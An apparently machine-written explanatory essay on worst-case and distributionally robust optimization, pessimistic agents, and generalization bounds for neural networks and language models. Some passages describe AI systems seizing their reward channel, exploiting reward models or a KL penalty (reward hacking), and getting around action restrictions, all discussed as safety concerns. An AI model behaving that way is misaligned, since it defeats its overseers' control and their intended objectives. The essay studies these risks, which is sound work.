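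Designers could try to enlarge U until it covers everything. If the workshop's products could take up to ten hours each, the robust plan would be ten tables a week, for $300. With no upper limit on the time, the only robust plan would be to make nothing. Someone who thinks that nobody should build advanced AI might accept the equivalent conclusion about AI. But the same reasoning would rule out every other technology, and even doing nothing isn't safe if U includes disasters that the technology would have prevented.

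A sceptic can conclude from this that worst-case safety arguments are ill-posed. It's reasonable to expect anyone who recommends a design on worst-case grounds to state what the adversary can do. Even for antennas and factories, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski list choosing a reasonable uncertainty set as one of robust optimization's two major challenges.

But a danger can be real before anyone has formalized it. PILOT4's standard solution would have been useless even if no one had written down an uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that engineers often make the parts of a railway bridge 30 to 50% thicker than the calculations require, partly to allow for errors in the model. They also doubt that probabilities reassure people about something they do only once. Someone who plays a lottery every week for life can rely on the odds averaging out, but someone with a single pension can't.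 This doubt also applies to a decision that could permanently remove human control.

The fragile solutions also support a central part of the safety argument, because they arose without an adversary. The solver maximized the model's objective, which led it to a point where small errors in the model had very large effects. Arbital's worry about strong optimization of a slightly wrong criterion is similar. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites a related theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Under this theorem, when resources are limited, strongly optimizing a measure that omits some of what people value can, in plausible settings, make the outcome arbitrarily bad by their full values.

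The globalized robust counterpart, as Ben-Tal and colleagues call it, partly protects against data outside the uncertainty set U. A plan must meet its constraints everywhere in U, and outside U it may violate them only in proportion to the distance from U. This requires a way to measure that distance. Thicker steel helps a bridge bear many unforeseen loads because the steel's strength and the loads can be measured on the same scale, but nobody has a comparable scale for the plans that a capable AI system might come up with.

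So the comparison is a reason not to demand safety in every conceivable case, but it doesn't refute the claim that a system may act in ways its designers' model doesn't include. One practical response is to restrict the system until its designers can list its possible actions. If a bank's software agent can move at most $10,000 a day between ten named accounts, the bank can lose at most $10,000 a day through those transfers, whatever the agent's goals. That limit no longer holds if the agent finds a way around the restriction, which a capable system might do.

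### Agents that assume the worst about the world

Another approach has the agent build the uncertainty set from its own uncertainty about the world. Earlier work on robust reinforcement learning needed approximate knowledge of how every action changes every state. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) objects that an agent could get this knowledge only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

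One proposed agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and updates its belief in each one as evidence arrives. It then takes the most probable models until together they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%. It picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. It can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose an action, and it always does so if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

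The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be an imaginary world that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking μ_E seriously. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. If w(μ_E) is the agent's initial belief in the imaginary world, then

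P(the agent is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The designers don't have to describe E, or even recognize it, but the set of world-models must contain the true world and be rich enough to include the imaginary one. The bound can also require extreme pessimism. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, reducing the chance to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period of mentor-led actions can help by increasing the agent's belief in the true world.

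The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would also avoid unprecedented benefits. It also doesn't rule out a catastrophe caused by the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often, but they have no bound on how long this takes. With a realistic set of world-models, the agent would also require far too much computation to be practical.

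Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism might discourage an agent from seizing its own reward channel. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the number someone types at a keyboard or on how satisfied that person is. Seizing the keyboard would earn a high reward in the first case but a low one in the second, so a pessimistic agent gives it a low value. They describe this as an informal argument that doesn't settle the matter.

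The 2024 paper examines a perturbation budget that developers of language models already use. They train a model to imitate human text, then train it further for reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original imitator. The penalty, called KL divergence, measures how much evidence an observer would get, on average, that the new policy is acting instead of the imitator. If the imitator gives some course of action a one-in-a-million chance, a new policy that always takes that course uses only about 20 bits of the budget.

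Cohen and colleagues argue that an ideal imitator would often leave such chances open, because in a new situation its training data don't rule out simple behaviour, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way. They also argue that a reward-maximizing policy is simple to describe. Their theorem shows that after a simple unprecedented event, some policy with nearly the highest possible reward has only a small KL divergence from the imitator. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

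They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The model still gave simple behaviour non-negligible probability, and an agent trained for reward within a KL budget exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say it could have occurred even if reward-maximizing policies aren't simple in practice.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over everything a person might do. In theory this avoids the problem, but exact versions require too much computation, and they had no approximation good enough to test.

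## Does optimizing for the worst distribution or group work for neural networks?

In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the planner specifies a set of probability distributions, then picks the decision that minimizes the highest expected loss across the set. For neural networks, DRO has worked best when people could name the groups a network was likely to do badly on and had labelled examples of each. Even then, much simpler methods have often done about as well.

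### Scarf's inventory problem

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Suppose a newsagent buys papers for $1, sells them for $5 and can't return leftovers. Daily demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Ordering 115 papers gives the highest guaranteed average profit. Under the worst distribution for that order, demand is 90 on four days out of five and 140 on the fifth, and profit still averages $360 a day.

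If the newsagent knew that demand followed a bell curve, the best order would be about 117, so protecting against every other shape of distribution costs very little here. Planning for the worst single day would be far more cautious. If demand could fall to zero, the newsagent could rule out a loss only by ordering no papers.

The general problem is

minimize over θ the largest E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] over all Q in 𝒬

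where θ is the decision, such as a network's weights, Z is a random case and 𝒬 is the uncertainty set, which many DRO papers call an ambiguity set. As in Wald's theory, the loss is still an average, and the worst case is only over distributions.

### What can the adversary do to the data?

Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share a mean and variance. Scarf's kind of set therefore includes implausible ones, such as a demand that is always either 90 or 140. Someone with plenty of data can instead start from the observed distribution P and include only distributions close to it. One way to define closeness is a divergence ball, which contains every Q with

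E_P[φ(Q/P)] ≤ ρ

Here φ is a convex function that equals zero at 1, and ρ is the adversary's budget. KL divergence, the penalty used in training language models, is one divergence of this form.

In a KL ball, the adversary can make observed cases more or less common but can't add new ones. A newsagent who has only seen demands of 90, 100 and 110 gets no protection against 111. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) uses this as an argument for Wasserstein balls, where the budget limits how far the adversary can move probability. Moving some from 110 to 111 uses little of the budget, and moving the same amount to 500 uses much more. This requires a sensible distance between cases, which is easy to find for newspaper sales but harder for photographs or sentences. The adversary in Xu and colleagues' theorem on support vector machines had a similar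 limit, a fixed total distance by which it could move training examples.

Another common set caps the weight of each example. With N training examples, each normally has a weight of 1/N. If the adversary can raise any weight to at most 1/(αN), it puts that maximum on the examples with the highest losses. The weighted loss is then the average over the worst fraction α of examples, which is CVaR. In the earlier example of ten investment returns, an α of 0.2 caps each weight at one half. The adversary puts half the weight on the loss of 50 and half on one of the gains of 10, so the expected loss is 20, as before.

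Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the standard duality for this set, an equality between the adversary's maximization and a much simpler minimization:

max over q of Σ qᵢℓᵢ = min over η of { η + (1/αN) Σ max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) }

The weights add to 1, so for any η the left-hand sum equals η + Σ qᵢ(ℓᵢ − η). No weight is above 1/(αN), and dropping the negative terms can only increase the sum, so the left side can't exceed the right. The two sides are equal when η is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR again. It simplifies computation because the trainer only has to find one extra number, η, instead of the adversary's N weights.

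CVaR also protects groups that nobody has identified, because any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data has an average loss no higher than CVaR at that α. Levy and colleagues proved that for convex losses, the computation needed to minimize CVaR doesn't have to grow with the size of the data set, although it grows in proportion to 1/α. Their methods trained linear models on digits and ImageNet with 9 to 36 times less computation than methods that go through all the data at every step.

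If the groups are known, the set can be every possible mixture of them. An average of the groups' losses can't exceed the largest one, so the worst mixture is always the worst group alone. This is group DRO:

minimize over θ the largest E[ℓ(θ; Z) | group g] over all groups g

### Why some robust classifiers are ordinary ones

With the two speech models from the first section, CVaR of the zero-one loss still favoured model A, although B was far better for speakers with the rare accent. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proved a similar result for divergence balls in general. Zero-one loss counts every error equally, so the adversary gains nothing by giving one error more weight than another, and the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary one. The classifier with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower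 worst-case rate, unless the worst-case rate has already reached 100%.

In practice, people train classifiers on smoother losses, which also penalize correct answers given with little confidence. Hu and colleagues showed that this doesn't solve the problem. With unlimited data and a completely flexible model, robust training leads to the same predictions as ordinary training. With limited data and two classes, ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle at any point where robust training can. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples, and doesn't in general make its error rate more robust.

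The theorem depends on using the error rate as the final measure. In regression, where the same graded loss can be used for both training and testing, DRO may provide real protection. For classification, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting the adversary with assumptions about which examples shift together, and group DRO is one way to do this.

### Waterbirds and blond men

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO on networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Its Waterbirds data set consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water, so the background is a useful but unreliable clue. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

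They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Both data sets have four groups, one for each combination of label and misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Training | Data | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
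|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

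With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. It did help on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe it as performing similarly to training on average loss. The networks had learned to classify nearly every training image correctly, including the rare ones. Training loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO had no high-loss group to give more weight. But a network can memorize the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognize other waterbirds on land, and the networks still often misclassified new images from the rare groups.

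*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves more generally that any method that works by reweighting training examples, including DRO, produces nearly the same model as ordinary training for sufficiently large linear models and very wide neural networks.

Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by preventing the networks from fitting all the training data, either by penalizing large weights (10,000 times as strongly as usual on Waterbirds) or by stopping training early. The network then had to make some training errors, and the objective determined which images it got wrong. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, a network trained the ordinary way classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for one trained with group DRO. Accuracy on new images was now much closer to training accuracy, so group DRO's advantage carried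 over to new images.

Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, helped further because small groups are easier to memorize. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

During training, the adversary sets the groups' weights using a method similar to multiplicative weights, and the network takes larger steps on examples from groups with larger weights. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

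A simpler alternative is to give rare groups a fixed extra weight. With careful tuning, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, where a program judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the figures were 64.8% and 77.7%. For convex losses, some choice of fixed weights always gives the robust solution, much like the least favorable beliefs in Wald's theory. Sagawa and colleagues show that this can fail for non-convex losses like those of neural networks. In their example, a compromise model has a loss of 0.6 on each of two cases, but under any fixed weighting, some model with a loss of 1.0 on one case has a lower weighted loss.

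### Balanced data and ordinary training

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried discarding data until every group was the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of 4,795 images. They ran each method five times with each of 50 random combinations of settings, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set.

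| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal-sized groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

CivilComments is a collection of online comments that programs sort into toxic and non-toxic. Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, the mean is 82.2% for balancing the groups to equal size and 81.3% for group DRO, and balancing ran about seven times faster. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because its misleading clue, a word such as "never", appears in only a small share of sentences, so balancing discards a lot of useful data to remove a fairly mild problem.

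Ordinary training also did far better here than in the earlier study, where its best worst-group accuracy was 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Much of group DRO's original advantage therefore probably came from how the experimenters tuned the ordinary networks. Group labels were more valuable for choosing the final model than for training it. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, group DRO's mean fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%.

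A harder task is to do well in a setting missing from the training data, such as recognizing objects in sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test bed of seven image collections for this task, and compared nine methods by training 45,900 networks. With the standard way of choosing models, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, group DRO 65.5%, and the best method 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say ordinary training did well because of larger networks, varied copies of the training images and careful tuning, and they leave open whether specialized methods could do better.

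DomainBed doesn't quite test what group DRO guarantees. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training groups, and sketches aren't a mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons. DomainBed also averages scores over test settings, so a method gets no extra credit for doing better on its worst one. But the result still matters for the broader hope that worst-case training would help in unfamiliar conditions.

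Sagawa also worked on *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of more realistic shifts. Its designers chose data sets on which models trained in the ordinary way became much less accurate after the shift, and left out real shifts that did little harm, so the benchmark can't show how often shifts cause large drops in accuracy. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* cites both benchmarks as evidence that specialized methods didn't beat ordinary training in most cases.

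### DRO for language models

Developers of language models have used DRO to decide how much of each kind of text to train on. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DoReMi, a 2023 method by Xie and colleagues that trains a small model with group DRO, treating sources of text as groups. It then uses the adversary's average weights to pick the data for a larger model. These weights are based on excess loss, which is how much worse the small model predicts a source than a reference model does. If they were based on the small model's loss alone, the adversary might put most of its weight on whichever text is hardest for any model to predict.

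*GRAPE* (2025) uses a similar game to favour the tasks improving most slowly. But these methods have practical problems. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), DoReMi's weights can swing widely during training, so finding a stable mixture may require going through much of the data. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, the same weakness Hu and colleagues found.

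DRO has also been applied to training on human preferences, where people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A model's users may have different preferences from the people who made the comparisons. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains the reward model, which predicts people's judgments, against every distribution of comparisons within a fixed distance of the original. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KL and Wasserstein sets to a method that needs no separate reward model. Its robust versions consistently beat the standard one when the reward used for evaluation differed from the one used in training. For a simple class of models, its error bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes 16 times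 as many. *TPO* (2026) covers simultaneous shifts in groups of people, their requests and their preferences.

Another use is to discourage reward hacking that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single predicted reward r with a distribution of possible rewards, and train on

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

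When β is very large, the formula gives the mean reward, and as β approaches zero, it gives the lowest possible reward. Suppose one answer is certain to have a reward of 4, while another has a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 0. The second has a mean of 9, but with β at 1 the formula gives it only 2.3, so the model would learn to prefer the first. The formula helps only if the reward model is uncertain about the answers it gets wrong. If the reward model gives a bad answer a reward of 10 with complete confidence, the formula also gives 10.

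Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, report clear gains on mathematics and science questions in experiments with three open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They group problems by how often the model currently solves them. One method gives more weight to groups with higher training loss, and a second gives some groups more attempts without raising the total number.

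The headline measure is pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. The first method raised it by about 5 to 7 percentage points, including from 56.3% to 63.7% on the middle-sized model, and the second did about as well. These results come from each run's best checkpoint, so they may be slightly inflated. In a smaller experiment, the first method also raised the worst group's success rate on a single attempt from 33.9% to 39.6%. The main evidence for this worst-case method is therefore an average, over problems, of the best of eight attempts. That is a reasonable measure for someone who can check the answers and keep a correct one, but it provides little evidence about how badly the model might fail.

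### Worst-group accuracy as another benchmark

In image classification, worst-group accuracy has become a benchmark score. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as the primary measure, and *SAGE* (2026) ranks methods by it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a new state of the art of over 90% on a version of Waterbirds whose training data contain no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. That result is impressive because group DRO would have no training examples of the groups it is supposed to protect.

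The new score does reveal failures that the average hides. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84%, while robust methods averaged between 63% and 95%. (The main analysis leaves out 33 of 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy was too low, though an appendix puts them back.)

But worst-group accuracy has the usual weaknesses of a benchmark. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another, and that some of the benchmarks weren't meaningful measures. They recommend choosing a method using the benchmark most similar to one's own problem.

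A theory meant to reduce dependence on one average gave researchers another average to compete on. Worst-group accuracy is still a mean within each group, and the worst group is chosen only from those that someone has already labelled. A score of 90% on Waterbirds means one error in ten for the worst group. That may be a great improvement for a bird classifier, but it gives no bound on a failure that would be catastrophic even once, or on one that nobody thought to make into a group.

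## Why did worst-case learning theory lose standing in the deep learning era?

Large networks can fit almost every training image, which caused problems for group DRO and a bigger problem for statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a program that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. The theory's standard guarantees cover the worst case, and for modern networks they gave bounds such as "the error rate is at most 1,400%", which are uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

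### A bound for every classifier and every distribution

Hoeffding's inequality covers only models fixed in advance, and training picks a network after looking at the data. The usual solution is to prove that training error is close to true error for every classifier the algorithm could pick, all at once. Theorists call this uniform convergence. For a class H of classifiers, it requires that

P( max over h in H of |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

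where R̂ is now the error on n training examples. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain, the same n must work for every distribution the examples could come from. The worst case is therefore over both classifiers and distributions. Nature still has to draw the training examples and the new cases independently from one distribution, so this adversary is much weaker than the one in online learning.

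Most classes contain infinitely many classifiers, so theorists measure their capacity instead of counting them. The best-known measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. A straight line can split three points on a page in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so lines have a VC dimension of 3. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has uniform convergence exactly when this number is finite. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a class with capacity d is

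ε ≈ √(d/n)

Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of a shopper who learns to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness. If the shopper separates them with a straight line, the capacity d is 3, and 300 mangoes bring the bound down to 0.1. For a network with a capacity of ten million and 50,000 training images, the bound is √200, or about 14. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative. Lowering it to 0.1 would take a billion images.

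In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) give upper bounds of 26 to 187 million on the VC dimension of some simple networks for MNIST, which has 55,000 training images. They note that even 72 units in the first layer are enough to make generalization bounds based on VC dimension vacuous. Each unit has a weight for each of an image's 784 pixels, so 72 units have 56,448 weights, slightly more than the number of training images.

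### Networks that memorized noise

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the bounds were merely loose and capacity was still the right explanation for generalization. The researchers replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck", and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings.

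| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| Small AlexNet | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain three-layer network | True | 100% | 52.4% |
| Plain three-layer network | Random | 100% | 10.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The networks had memorized 50,000 meaningless labels, which took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger network fit 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

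The two Inception networks have the same size and training method, so capacity alone can't explain why the gap between training and test accuracy is 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Any bound that covers both cases must be at least 90 points. Worst-case bounds are therefore loose partly because they cover random labels, on which the networks really do fail but which nobody who trains a classifier expects to face.

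Zhang and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change an algorithm's result, but it doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish true labels from random ones either. Regularization wasn't essential, since Inception's test accuracy on the true labels fell only from 89.1% to 85.8% when it was trained without random cropping or a penalty on large weights.

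### Why refined versions could still fail

Many theorists next tried to leave out the networks that training never produces on real data, for example by measuring how far a network's weights move from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds behave on MNIST as the training set size n grows. The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), while the bounds rose roughly like n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the network made about 70% fewer errors, but the bound on its errors grew more than sixfold. These results were for networks whose weights were updated after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

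Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether even the best possible bound of this kind would work. In one of their examples, a wide two-layer network learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. It made few errors on random new points. They moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network got all of these points wrong, even when there were about 60,000 of them.

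The altered data set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, since both consist of random points on the spheres. Uniform convergence requires every network that training might produce to have about the same error on every plausible data set as it has in general. Here the network's general error is some small ε, but its error on the altered set is 1, so the bound on the difference can't be lower than 1 − ε. Theorists may exclude a small share of unlucky data sets, but they have to exclude the same ones for every network, and each network has its own bad set. The bound is therefore nearly vacuous even if every network in the class has low general error.

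This proof concerns particular tasks and covers bounds that limit the gap in both directions. It leaves open that uniform convergence could work when trainers add explicit regularization, and it does not contradict the 1971 theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

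### PAC-Bayes and compressed networks

By then, Dziugaite and Roy had already found a bound that wasn't vacuous. Their starting point was that "we are operating far from the worst case", so a useful bound has to depend on the data. They used a theorem in the PAC-Bayes family, which David McAllester introduced in 1999. Before seeing any data, the theorist picks a probability distribution P over the network's weights. After training, the theorist picks another distribution Q around the weights that training found. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true error of networks drawn from Q is at most

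(their average training error) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

The KL divergence measures how far Q, the distribution chosen after seeing the data, is from P, the one chosen before. If a large region of weights around the trained network works nearly as well, Q can be broad and the divergence stays small. The size of the whole class doesn't appear in the formula.

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, then searched for the Q with the best bound. For a network with one layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights, the results were:

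| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the original network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Test error of networks drawn from Q | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| PAC-Bayes bound on error | 16.1% | Vacuous |

The formula above gives a bound of about 24% for the true labels, and a sharper version gives the 16.1%. Across six networks the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, each holding with probability 96.5%. Unlike capacity, the divergence can differ between true and random labels, because memorizing random labels moves the weights much further from those that were likely under P.

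The bound is about five times the error that Dziugaite and Roy measured, and it applies to a network with random noise added to its weights at each use. The 10,000 test images give a far better estimate of the network's error, to within about half a percentage point. The bound is valuable as an explanation. It is still a worst-case guarantee because it holds for any distribution the images might come from, but it is small when the data turn out to be easy.

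Compression gives a simpler bound of the same kind. A file of C bits can describe at most 2^C networks, so a theorist can use Hoeffding's bound for k models with k = 2^C. The gap between training and true error is then at most about

√( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With 50,000 training images, a network that compresses to one kilobyte has a gap of at most about 24 points between training and test error. For a network that compresses to one megabyte, the bound is over 700 points. The number of weights before compression doesn't matter. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites a 2022 result that used compression to put an upper bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights.

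### What the bounds for language models cover

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their usual loss is the number of bits of surprise per token. Researchers call a bound on this loss vacuous if it is no better than the loss from random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds by treating each training document as one example. Because there are far fewer documents than weights, this method required compressing the models so much that they no longer wrote grammatical text.

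The follow-up by Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counts tokens instead of documents, so much milder compression is enough. It gives bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models, with each weight rounded to about two bits, on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | Bits per token, at most | Wrong first guesses, at most |
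|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

A loss of 4.28 bits is like choosing among about 19 equally likely tokens, compared with about 32,000 for random guessing. The largest model has the loosest bound because its file is bigger and the amount of data is the same.

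These bounds cover only the average loss when the passages in the collection stay fixed and the next token after each one is redrawn. Lotfi and colleagues state that the bounds don't extend to new passages. They argue that this average is still meaningful, because many different tokens could follow most passages, and because an estimate of it for GPT-2 models had a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks.

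Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. In their typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits) and the bound adds about 1.8. The model's predictions might be as uncertain as a choice among 7 equally likely tokens, but the bound guarantees only that they are no more uncertain than a choice among about 45. Random guessing is a choice among 50,000. The bound improves as models get larger, because their loss varies less from token to token and rounding their weights does less harm, but the largest terms in its main version don't shrink.

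Even a perfect bound of this kind would limit only the average error in predicting text. Finzi and colleagues say that bounding the quality of what a model writes may be more relevant. Progress since then has been uneven. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) still calls meaningful bounds for large language models notoriously difficult, and derives bounds for the choice of prompt instead. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for the smallest GPT-2, compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

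### Did deep learning need a new theory?

Wilson argues that worst-case learning theory didn't lose standing. In Wilson's view, the mistake was to think that a learner must choose from a small set of models. It can choose from a huge set if it has a mild preference for simple solutions, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. For example, someone can fit points on a graph with a polynomial of degree 150 but penalize the higher powers more heavily. If the points lie near a simple curve, the polynomial will follow it, and if they are pure noise, it can still pass through all of them. The networks in the random-label experiment behave the same way, and polynomials are well understood. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, which are based on decades-old ideas, describe this behaviour.

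Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations based on simplicity. The classical theorems link the simplicity of a class of models to good performance on new data. Newer explanations call an individual network simple and often assume, without a theorem, that this kind of simplicity also leads to good performance.

Wilson can cite a theorem about individual networks, under which a network with a short file has a small gap between training and test error. But the theorem holds for any file format fixed before seeing the data, even one that gives the shortest files to the strangest networks. Its guarantee is useful only if the chosen format gives short files to the networks that training finds. The theorem doesn't explain why training on real data finds networks with short files in a sensible format, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument doesn't either.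 So Wilson seems right that old mathematics can accommodate deep learning, but that mathematics didn't predict how well deep learning would work.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, at the field's largest conference, then called NIPS, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi, who worked at Google, said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He thought the field, like alchemy, was making useful discoveries without understanding them. According to a listener's post, *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)*, he also said he missed the conference's "rigor police".

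Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called Rahimi's alchemy comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that understanding is good, but so is inventing new methods, and that in the history of technology the invention has almost always come before the theory. He compared using only well-understood methods to looking for lost car keys under the streetlight. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a cryptography teacher, took up the streetlight comparison and added that cryptography had also been a kind of alchemy before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory.

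The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht said that they hadn't meant it as an insult and that nobody wanted less practical success. Nor were they asking for a return to capacity bounds, which Recht had helped to discredit a year before. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed habits for careful experiments, such as removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter.

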